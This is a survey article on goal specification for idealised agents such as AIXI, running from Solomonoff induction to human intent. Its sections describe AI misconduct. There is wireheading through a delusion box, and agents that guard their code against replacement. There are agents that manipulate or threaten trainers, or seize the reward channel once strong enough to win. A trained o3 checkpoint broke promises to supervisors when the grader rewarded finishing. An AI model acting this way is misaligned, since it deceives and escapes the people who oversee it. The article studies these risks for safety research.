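# Specifying goals for idealised agents such as AIXI: from sequence prediction to human intent

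## Universal sequence prediction and the AIXI agent (1964 to 2005)

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that learns to act well in surroundings it knows nothing about. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, which treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data, with decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. Nobody can run AIXI, but researchers use it to study the difficulties of building an intelligent machine that would remain even with unlimited computing power.

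One remaining problem is how to specify the goal. AIXI tries to maximise its reward, a number it receives along with its other inputs. A person who wants such an agent to cure a disease has to ensure that this number is high exactly when the work goes well, even if the agent becomes much cleverer than the person. Since 2011, a small literature has developed on finding better objectives. These are goals about the world itself, or about what people want, stated precisely enough for an ideal agent to pursue. All of this work builds on Solomonoff's predictor and Hutter's agent.

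### Solomonoff induction

Suppose a source emits bits one at a time, and the task is to give a probability for the next bit. Anyone who knows the process that generates the bits can compute this probability. Solomonoff asked what to do when the process is unknown. He proposed starting with every process that a computer could carry out and using the observed bits to adjust how much weight each one gets.

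Fix a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program, and write its programs as strings of bits in a code where no complete program is the opening part of another. Now feed the machine coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program p, of length ℓ(p), is 2^(−ℓ(p)), so a 10-bit program turns up once in 1,024 tries. The universal prior of a bit string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

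ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Strictly, the sum includes only minimal programs, so bits the machine never reads do not count. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents the sum as a compromise between Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation, and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits. All fitting programs stay in the sum, but shorter ones count for more.

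The probability that bit b follows the string x is then the conditional probability ξ(xb)/ξ(x). Conditioning on the data eliminates programs whose output contradicts it and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged.

A toy version with three programs shows the arithmetic. Suppose that on some machine the programs have the lengths below, and ignore all others.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Share after 010 | Share after 0101 | Share after 01010 |
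|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeat 01 forever | 4 bits | 1/16 | 8/11 | 8/9 | 1 |
| B: repeat 010 forever | 6 bits | 1/64 | 2/11 | 0 | 0 |
| C: print 0101, then 1s forever | 7 bits | 1/128 | 1/11 | 1/9 | 0 |

After 010, all three programs still fit. A and C continue with a 1 and B continues with a 0, so the predictor assigns probability 9/11, or 82%, to a 1. The next bit is 1, which rules out B. A now continues with a 0 and C with a 1, so the predictor assigns probability 8/9 to a 0. The next bit is 0, which leaves only A. If it had been a 1, only C would have been left, with all the weight, although it started with an eighth of A's. The real sum has infinitely many terms, including programs that print 01 a thousand times and then switch to something else. Some of these always remain, but encoding the switching point takes extra bits, so they carry little weight.

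Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. Let D be a 7-bit program that prints 0101 and then either halts or runs forever without printing again. After 0101, D fits the data but predicts no next bit. The shares of A, C and D are 8/10, 1/10 and 1/10, so the predictor gives 0.8 to a 0, 0.1 to a 1, and 0.1 to no bit at all. In symbols, ξ(x0) + ξ(x1) < ξ(x). A belief distribution that loses probability in this way is called a semimeasure. One can rescale the numbers to add up to 1, but Hutter notes that the rescaled version loses the useful property that a computer can approximate it steadily from below. One cannot remove the silent programs either, because no general procedure can determine whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print again. How an agent should interpret the missing probability later became a separate question.

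### The error bound and its conditions

The table shows why the method's guarantee holds. After 010, program A held a share of 8/11. The predictor then gave probability 9/11 to the next bit and 8/9 to the one after it, and 9/11 × 8/9 = 8/11. As long as the sequence follows A, the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the actual bits cannot fall below A's starting share. Repeatedly giving low probability to the actual next bit would drive that product towards zero, so the predictor can do this only a limited number of times, and the limit depends on A's length.

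The same reasoning covers random sources. Let μ be the true distribution of the sequence, and let K(μ) be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

Σₜ E[(ξ(0 | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(0 | x₁…xₜ₋₁))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant,

where the sum runs over all time steps t from 1 to infinity and E is the average over sequences drawn from μ. In words: take the gap between the predicted and the true probability of the next bit, square it, and add up these squares forever. The expected total is finite, and it is at most about 0.35 for each bit of the true process's description. If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most 347, give or take the constant. It follows that the prediction misses by more than a tenth on fewer than about 35,000 steps, on average, in the whole infinite sequence. The theorem requires nothing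 of μ except that some program can compute it.

Hutter extended the result from probabilities to decisions. Suppose that each prediction costs something between 0 and 1, depending on what was predicted and what came. Let L(ξ) be the expected total cost for someone who predicts with ξ, and L(μ) the cost for someone who knows the truth. Then

L(ξ) − L(μ) ≤ 2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2 √(L(μ) · ln 2 · K(μ)).

The extra loss per prediction therefore shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of predictions. Hutter concludes that sequence prediction has a universal solution if computational limits are ignored.

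The universal prior is incomputable, and so is any predictor guaranteed to learn every computable sequence. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can write a program that runs it and prints the opposite of the bit it favours. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor is wrong about it at every step. This construction doesn't work against Solomonoff's method only because no program can run that method.

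The method also depends on the choice of U. A program for one universal machine will run on another with an interpreter in front of it, so switching machines changes each K by at most a fixed number of bits. The effect of that constant disappears in the limit of infinite data, but it can dominate when there is little data. If "repeat 01" took 14 bits on some machine and the other lengths stayed the same, program C would start with 128 times the weight of A. A badly chosen machine delays a predictor's learning, but it may also keep an agent from ever trying the action that would correct its beliefs.

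### From predictor to agent

Solomonoff's predictor observes a sequence without influencing it. Legg's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) contrasts predicting the movements of the planets, which the forecast does not affect, with playing chess, where a player's moves affect what they see next. Hutter extended the universal prior to the second case.

In the AIXI model, the agent emits an action aₖ at each time step k, and the environment returns a percept eₖ. The percept consists of an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, a number within fixed limits. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy π is a rule that picks an action for each history. The environment is a program q that takes in the actions up to the present and prints the next percept. Hutter pictures the agent and environment as two machines joined by a pair of tapes, one carrying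 actions and the other percepts. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access.

The universal prior now needs only one change, which is to make actions an input:

ξ(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q that answer the actions a₁…aₖ with the percepts e₁…eₖ.

Up to a constant factor, this equals a mixture of all probabilistic hypotheses ν, each weighted by 2^(−K(ν)). Some environment programs stop producing output, as program D did, so this ξ is also a semimeasure.

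To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead to a final step m. Write V(h) for the most reward it can expect after history h. Then

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h a) · [r + V(h a e)],

with V equal to zero once step m is over. For each possible action a, the agent goes through every percept e that might follow and adds the reward r inside that percept to the best it could expect from there on. It averages these totals with the probabilities that ξ gives to the percepts, and takes the action with the highest average. Since V appears on both sides, the rule nests inside itself once for every step that remains. Unrolled, it becomes the AIXI equation:

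aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{eₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Each operation ranges over the symbols in braces, "arg max" means the action that gives the maximum, and the last sum covers every program q that outputs e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ. Maximising and averaging alternate because the agent's actions alternate with the environment's percepts, and a later action may depend on earlier percepts.

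The nesting makes AIXI explore when the expected gain from what it learns exceeds the reward it gives up, without a separate bonus for novelty. Suppose only two environment programs still fit the history. In both, pressing the left button gives a reward of 0.5. The right button gives nothing in the shorter program and 1 in the other, which is two bits longer. The two extra bits make the longer program a quarter as probable as the shorter one, so their weights are 4/5 and 1/5. An agent that looked only one step ahead would press left, because the expected reward is 0.5 for left and 0.2 for right. With n steps to go, pressing left throughout yields 0.5n. Pressing right once and then staying with whichever button has proved better yields an expected 4/5 · 0.5(n − 1) + 1/5 · n = 0.6n − 0.4, which is more when n exceeds 4.

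The example also shows how much depends on the final step m. Hutter calls this choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. Many later versions replace the cut-off with a discount γ, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards more the further off they are.

The guarantees for agents are weaker than those for prediction, and Hutter gives two examples that show why. In the first, the opening action leads either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. Two equally simple worlds differ only in which action leads where, so whichever action an agent with no prior knowledge picks, it ends up in hell in one of them. In the second example, only one of a very large number of actions earns reward. Any agent may have to try nearly all of them, so the number of errors can reach the order of 2^K(μ), whereas a predictor's surprises grow only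 in proportion to K(μ). In addition, the mixture ξ converges to the truth along the history that the agent produces, but nothing ensures that it becomes right about actions the agent never takes.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This turned out to be a weak guarantee, because Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that every policy is Pareto optimal. Legg reports a more useful result, that universal agents approach the best possible behaviour in any setting where a general agent can do so at all.

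Hutter also defined a computable variant, AIXItl. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long, use at most t units of time per step, and have a formal proof that they never overestimate their expected reward. At each step it follows the program with the highest estimate. The search for proofs takes even longer than the steps that follow, whose running time grows as t · 2^l, so AIXItl is limited to toy problems. Hutter's 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, contains the full proofs for the wider theory.

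### Where the goal comes from

A predictor needs no goal beyond accuracy, and each new bit shows how good the last prediction was. Even where some mistakes are worse than others, the difference matters only when somebody acts on the forecast, and ξ is the same either way. The AIXI equation, by contrast, needs an objective, which no amount of data could supply. Hutter used the sum rₖ + … + rₘ, where each term is a number that the environment sends. Replacing this sum with another quantity while keeping ξ would produce an agent with the same beliefs but quite different behaviour.

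Hutter's reason was practical. He wrote in 2000 that AI systems should aim to be useful to humans, but that except in special cases nobody knows in advance which utility function this implies. He offered a theory that "formally solves the problem of unknown goal and environment", where a formal solution is a rigorous definition that uniquely determines the answer. The theory treats the unknown goal as part of the unknown environment. Each program q prints rewards along with observations, so the agent learns what earns reward from the same stream that teaches it about everything else. Humans will eventually be part of that environment, and they control the reward because, in Hutter's words, "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". He repeated the argument almost word for word in the 2003 account.

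Specifying a goal through rewards works well for chess. The agent receives 1 at the end of a game it has won without illegal moves and 0 otherwise. Because the rules define winning, the reward matches the goal. If the goal is to be useful to humans, a person or a machine built by one must produce the right reward at every step. The reward also carries little information. Hutter has in mind actions and percepts that together take up something like 2^16 bits, about the size of a picture, while the reward might be a single bit. He advises trainers to begin with simple tasks and to reward roughly the better half of the agent's outputs, because one bit then carries the most information. The trainer's reasons for giving a reward don't appear in the equation. Hutter saw that a clever enough agent might manipulate or threaten its teachers, or "directly hack into its reward feedback", though he expected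 AIXI to resist hacking its feedback where reward served its survival.

The same feature appears in the measure of intelligence that grew out of AIXI. If AIXI is the most intelligent agent, one can turn the theory round and grade every other agent on the same scale, which Legg and Hutter did in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν,

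where V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect in ν. The score is thus an average over all computable tasks in which simple tasks count for more, and AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. It is as incomputable as AIXI, so a usable test has to estimate it, as Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of tying intelligence to the quality of decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. That objection reaches AIXI as well, since its claim to be the best agent holds only relative to those weights. For the choice of goals, what counts is that the measure includes every computable reward function and ranks them by nothing except simplicity. A high score means skill at raising whatever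 number the environment sends. It carries no information about whether the number is worth raising.

### AIXI's standing in 2026

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter's own retrospective, describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", and it still serves that role. The standard introduction is now the 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place AIXI at the far end of a continuum that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence, as a limit that real systems can approach only from below. The group works mostly at Google DeepMind and includes both Hutter and Legg, so its high regard for the theory is unsurprising, but it is careful to state that AIXI earns the most reward on average over all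 computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, and not the most in each environment.

They also acknowledge that modern AI does not owe its progress mainly to this theory, and they compare the situation with thermodynamics, which does not by itself explain how to build a combustion engine. They do see a link through prediction. Training a large model to predict text from the whole internet is, in their view, a limited approximation to universal compression, and AIXI's structure would suggest adding explicit planning on top. They say it is an open question how far today's agents already do this.

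Genewein and colleagues list several shortcomings of AIXI. One is that AIXI is incomputable, so its own set of hypotheses does not include it and it cannot represent itself as part of the world. Another is that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for a system meant to be useful in this one. They mention two remedies, a narrower set of hypotheses or a different universal machine. Both change what the agent believes but leave its objective as Hutter defined it in 2000. In their account, an environment consists of dynamics and a reward function, and the agent learns about its task from the reward signal.

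## Agents that take control of their own reward (from 2011)

In Hutter's model, the environment writes the reward on a tape that the agent reads. In a real machine, the reward would have to travel along a physical route, called the reward channel, perhaps from a trainer's keyboard through a cable to a memory chip. A machine that learns how the world works will also learn how this channel works. Researchers call it wireheading when an agent alters the channel to raise its reward reading, instead of doing what people meant the reading to measure. Hutter mentioned the possibility in 2000, and *Delusion Box*, a wiki entry on the subject, credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with an early argument that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau modelled the problem formally in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* and asked whether agents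 with other goals would behave better.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which represents the world, and a delusion box, which alters what the agent observes. At each step the inner environment produces an observation oᵉ. The box applies a function d, which can turn any observation into any other, and the agent receives only the result, o = d(oᵉ). The agent writes d itself, since each of its actions consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, and the inner environment has no access to the box's program. The box stands for any means by which a clever machine could control its own inputs, such as rewiring its sensors with a soldering iron or taping a picture over its camera.

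All four agents in the paper predict and plan as AIXI does. They differ in their utility function u(h) of the history h and in the future steps they count.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest percept | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations meet the goal (once at most), otherwise 0 | All, each half as much as the one before | Yes |
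| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total weight of the programs that still fit the history | Only the step m steps ahead | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent, of which AIXI is a special case, can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of more than P per step. Leaving it alone gives less than P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box always gives the maximum reward. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.7, this threshold is about 77%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P to pass the threshold.

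The threshold can be far lower for the goal-seeking agent. Its utility depends only on what it observes, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the goal is to see a finished bridge, three faked observations would meet the test, and building the bridge takes ten steps. Faking is worth at least P · 2^(−3) and building at most 2^(−10), so the agent fakes the bridge once P exceeds 2^(−7), which is less than 1%.

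The prediction-seeking agent gains from the delusion box because it can use the box to feed itself observations it can always predict. Ring and Orseau's argument depends on how quickly the agent discovers this. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight, so the number of errors needed to learn that a hypothesis is true is roughly the number of times its starting weight must double to reach 1. If all the programs that contain a delusion box together hold 1/32 of the weight, about five errors will convince the agent that it has one. Learning the details of a world whose program is 1,000 bits long could take about a thousand errors. The agent therefore finds the box long before it understands the world, and after that, observing the world only leads to more wrong predictions.

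The knowledge-seeking agent does best when its observations rule out as many environment programs as possible, and the delusion box doesn't help it do this. Once the agent has programmed the box to ignore the inner environment, that program alone determines what the agent observes. Every environment that contains a delusion box then predicts the same observations, so none of them is ruled out, and ξ(h) cannot fall below their combined weight. To reduce ξ(h) further, the agent has to observe the inner environment.

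Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent's use of the box to human drug use, but point out that the box does not impair the agent's intelligence. Because the reward is a separate part of the percept, the agent can overwrite it and still observe everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the real environment.

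They present all this as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems with proofs. The statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an idealised version that already knows its true environment, though they expect the learning version to end up behaving the same way. On this basis they suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence.

The suggestion has problems that the delusion box does not reveal. One is that the agent can score well by watching noise. Each toss of a fair coin halves the weight of the programs that fit the agent's history, so it scores well without learning anything useful. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter dealt with this in 2013 by changing the utility to information gain, the expected change in the agent's beliefs over probabilistic hypotheses. Once the agent is sure that the coin is fair, further tosses gain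 it nothing. A harder problem is that this kind of utility function ignores what people want. The agent will take the laboratory apart if it would learn most by doing so. Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal, an agent that learns from evidence what to value, could at least take human wishes into account.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

Nothing in the model can hurt an agent that retreats into the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's second setting removes this protection by placing the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast external computer runs whatever code is there. Each action includes a proposal for the agent's next code, and each percept includes the code that will actually run.

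For comparison, they introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step where its code is the original and 0 otherwise. In some environments this agent stops exploring. For example, a world might delete the agent's program for one step whenever it takes action 0. Once the agent considers such a world likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it would never find out if the action became harmless.

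The main result in this setting is that an optimal reward-seeking agent can behave exactly like a survival agent. Suppose the environment can either leave the agent alone or replace it with a "simpleton", a program that repeats one fixed action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. Suppose also that the agent still receives information about the world alongside the faked reward. The intact agent always sets its reward to 1 and the simpleton always gets 0, so the reward is 1 exactly when the agent's code is intact. This is the survival agent's utility function, and since the reward-seeking and survival agents also have the same horizon, they act identically. The reward-seeking agent was not given a goal of staying alive, but it acts to protect its code because being replaced is the only way it can lose reward.

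The proof covers only this special case with two possible programs, and Ring and Orseau extend it to real agents by analogy. They describe the blinded agents as conflicted, because deluding themselves maximises utility but staying alive may require information from outside. They expect a goal-seeking agent either to pursue its goal honestly or to make itself safe before using the box, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because it needs its intelligence to learn, and the threat of death makes it more timid. But staying intact gives it no utility by itself, so it still has a reason to interact with the world.

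### When seizing the channel pays

The delusion box takes no effort to use and works immediately. Capturing a real reward channel would take some effort, and the agent would lose reward in the meantime. Suppose that honest work earns a reward of 0.7 per step, while seizing the channel earns nothing for two steps and 1 per step after that. With n steps remaining, honest work earns 0.7n in total and seizing the channel earns n − 2. Seizing it is better when 0.3n > 2, or when n is more than about 6.7. The agent therefore works if six steps remain, earning 4.2 rather than 4, and seizes the channel if seven remain, earning 5 rather than 4.9.

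If the agent discounts future reward instead of stopping at a fixed step, it seizes control when γ² is greater than 0.7, or γ greater than about 0.84. With a fixed stopping point, if honest work earns reward r per step and the seizure takes k steps, the break-even point is k/(1 − r) steps. Raising the reward for honest work to 0.99 per step therefore moves the break-even point for a two-step seizure out to 200 steps. But a trainer who gives 0.99 for nearly everything has little room left to distinguish good work from bad.

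The agent's choice also depends on its chance of success. Suppose an attempt to seize the reward channel works with probability p, and failure means no reward ever again. Seizing the channel then brings an expected reward of p(n − 2). With p at 0.9, the agent seizes it when more than nine steps remain. With p at 0.7 or below, it never does, however many steps remain, because honest work brings at least as much expected reward at every step. An agent could thus behave well while it is weak and seize the channel when it becomes strong enough, without any change in its goal.

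### Two hypotheses about where reward comes from

In these examples, the agent already knows that altering the channel will raise its reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne asked why an agent would come to believe this if reward had always accompanied good work during its training.

Their thought experiment involves a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera reads. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that the box removes the difficulty of judging how good the world is, leaving only the difficulty of conveying that judgement. The designers can't just type in "make the world better", because there is no clear way to turn text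 into a program that selects actions accordingly.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Either its reward equals the number on the box, and so tracks the state of the world, or its reward equals the number that reaches the camera. The two numbers have always matched. Cohen and Hutter explain in a summary for The Decoder that the agent can test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Because the camera supplies the reward, the agent will receive the number on the paper, which rules out the box hypothesis.

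The argument rests on six assumptions, which in plain words are these:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent comes up with hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the hypothesis that reward tracks the world and against the one that reward tracks the incoming number.
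4. A test that separates the two hypotheses costs little reward according to both.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a contest, if winning is possible.

Assumption 1 ensures that the agent thinks of the camera hypothesis, and assumption 3 ensures that it takes the hypothesis seriously. Assumptions 2 and 4 lead it to run the test. These four assumptions are enough to conclude that the agent will intervene in its own reward. To conclude that it would endanger people, we also need assumption 5, so that some way of securing the reward exists, and assumption 6, so that people cannot stop the agent.

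How small the bias in assumption 3 has to be depends on the horizon. Suppose honest work still earns 0.7 a step and preparing the paper test means giving up one step's reward. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can then get a reward of 1 at every later step. If it is wrong, the agent goes back to work, having lost 0.7. When the camera hypothesis has a probability of 1/8, the test is worth running with 20 or more steps to go. When its probability is 1 in 1,000, the agent needs about 2,300 steps. Under the universal prior, a bias of that size corresponds to about ten extra bits of program length. Designers relying on such a bias would have to make it strong enough that the test isn't worth running even with the agent's whole future ahead of it.

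The argument that tampering leads to catastrophe depends on the agent seeking ever more certainty of reward. The Decoder piece describes an agent that keeps trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans might damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce that risk a little further. With a million steps to go, raising the chance of full reward from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth 900 steps of reward, while the agent gains nothing by leaving energy for people. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would compete with humans for every usable joule on Earth. This is the least secure part of the argument, because Ring and Orseau's agents could also seek safety by hiding or negotiating. Whether conflict is the better plan depends on how easily the agent would win, which assumption 6 takes for granted.

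A design can avoid this conclusion by violating one of the assumptions or by planning over a short horizon. For example, the agent that receives 0.7 a step and has six steps left would not seize control of its reward. Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments might ban artificial agents that operate among people and use extensive computation to plan over the long term. The 2022 paper also extends the argument to assistance games, in which the machine learns its goal from a human's behaviour.

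### Whether trained systems pursue reward

All of these arguments concern agents that choose their actions by expected reward. A neural network trained with rewards may be a different kind of thing, as Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He accepts that AIXI in theory maximises reward. His point is about what training does to a network. In the methods he has in mind, a network with adjustable numbers θ produces an action a, a grader supplies a reward R, and the training program changes θ in the direction

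R · ∇ log π(a | h),

which makes rewarded actions more likely in similar situations. Here R sets the size of a correction, and the network need not ever receive it as an input. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. These could include a representation of reward, but they could equally be an interest in the task, or a bundle of habits.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Being good at getting reward is not enough. A network that has only earned reward by solving puzzles may leave the reward counter alone even if it understands that it could change the counter, much as a person can predict that a drug would be pleasant and still decline it. In a note added in 2023, he limited the claim to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly,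 without planning in a learned model of the world. The essay therefore does not cover agents that do plan this way, which are closer to AIXI.

An AI that does not pursue reward may still try to control its reward channel. *Reward is not the optimization target* includes a remark by Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to stop training from changing its values. Cohen argues that the agent's underlying motive doesn't matter. If a game-playing agent learns what counts as success from the rewards it observes, and then pursues success, it satisfies the first four assumptions whether it wants reward itself or only wants to win. His argument holds for any agent that revises its idea of success in this way, but Turner doubts that trained networks do.

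Cole Wyeth, another AIXI researcher, gave another answer in 2026 in discussion with Cohen. Developers train a competent system on a very wide range of tasks that have almost nothing in common except reward. Habits that earned reward in one task will fail in another, so a system that keeps succeeding through many such changes may have learned to find out what earns reward and do it. Wyeth also expects future systems to keep learning as they work and to receive many rewards during a long task, which would make their situation more like AIXI's. He argues that a change in conditions large enough to disrupt the system's goals should also disrupt its abilities, in reply to those who think a hidden proxy goal will surface once conditions change.

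That last step is doubtful. When a system's beliefs fail in new conditions, it sees its predictions go wrong and can correct those beliefs. But if its goal differs from the one its developers intended, its observations may not correct the goal. Wyeth himself is unsure whether a system would keep pursuing reward after deployment, or after it had thought about its own place in the world. The argument from variety does not depend on this, however. It implies that reward-seeking should become more common as training goes on, which researchers can test.

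### Tests on trained models

Testing directly for reward-seeking is difficult, because a model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what its grader rewards behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Prompting a model to choose between intent and reward does not help much, since it may recognise the test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, addressed this problem by changing what the model believes.

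Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of Python code and users who prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared their code. If the grader's preference influences the model more than the users' preference does, each copy will use its own grader's preferred style more often than the other copy does.

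The documents had to set two authorities against each other. In early trials they described only one, and models drew conclusions about the others. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law prefers a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The team tested the two-sided version on three models it had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. This version identified the right authority each time on short Python tasks.

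Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three points of style, the model's tendency to side with the grader over other authorities grew during the run. When two other authorities conflicted, such as users and leadership, its tendency to side with one over the other changed little. Learning to follow instructions from anyone would not explain that pattern.

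The most striking test involved honesty. The model had made a supervisor a promise that it could keep only by failing to complete its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who preferred honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of the o3 run | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
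| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the columns grows from 16 points to 78. The late version already broke its promises at a rate close to the 87% before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, making it more honest than the early version. Its good conduct seems to have depended on what it thought would score well.

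In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. Other observations in the paper suggest that models can represent their graders without mentioning them. Researchers found internal signals in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that track how easily an environment can be cheated. Pushing the model's activity away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

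These findings are evidence against the idea that training only ever produces habits. The late o3 version behaved much like a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, at least on coding tasks. It still differs substantially from the agents of 2011 and 2022, because it acted on beliefs about what a grader prefers, and the tests gave it no chance to take over the grader and keep others away from it. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases graders to protect some other goal. The two would act alike under supervision but could act differently afterwards, since a model with another goal has no reason to keep guarding a reward signal once it no longer needs the grader's approval.

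The effect also does not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a small project from a training course, and Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which feature of training matters.

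Varied training is one possible cause of reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model in which a system can earn reward either through behaviours that involve no thought of reward or by reasoning about what the reward is. The system practises reasoning about reward in every environment, but it practises a habit only in the environment where that habit works. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and a plot of the required variety against the starting frequency is close to a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales.

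In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They checked it against training runs on several models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Experiments can refute this version of the argument from variety, but it concerns which traits spread, not what a reward-seeking system would do with an unguarded channel.

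Such a system need not pursue reward, either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training would favour about equally, because all of them lead to behaviour that training reinforces, but it considers none of them certain to arise. Inoculation prompting may help. Developers instruct the model during training to do what a flawed grader would reward, so that a model that simply follows instructions scores nearly as well as one that seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues regard this as a partial remedy, since models trained this way can still generalise badly.

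## Utility functions over what the agent does and sees (from 2012)

Another response to wireheading was to do without the reward, as Anja Heinisch proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2012. Heinisch was a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, which studied risks from advanced AI. Heinisch's example is an AIXI agent that gets its reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. A clever agent would notice that it could get the button pushed by threatening or deceiving Bob, or by having someone else take his place.

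Heinisch's alternative was to write the goal into the agent as a utility function u, which assigns a number to every possible history of actions and percepts. In the AIXI equation, u takes the place of the sum of rewards rₖ + … + rₘ:

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{eₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{eₘ} u(a₁e₁…aₘeₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

The rest of the equation stays the same. For a greenhouse agent, u might count the days on which the camera shows ripe tomatoes and subtract the number of times the agent switched on the heating. AIXI is the special case in which the percepts include rewards and u adds them up.

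Heinisch called this approach "strictly safer" than using rewards but also "strictly harder", because the designer must know the whole function in advance. Rewards are a special case of utility functions, so the best utility function is at least as good as the best reward scheme. But a badly chosen utility function could be worse than a reward that a trainer adjusts along the way, so the approach is not always safer. Hutter had chosen rewards because nobody knows in advance which function describes usefulness to humans.

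### What a fixed utility function changes

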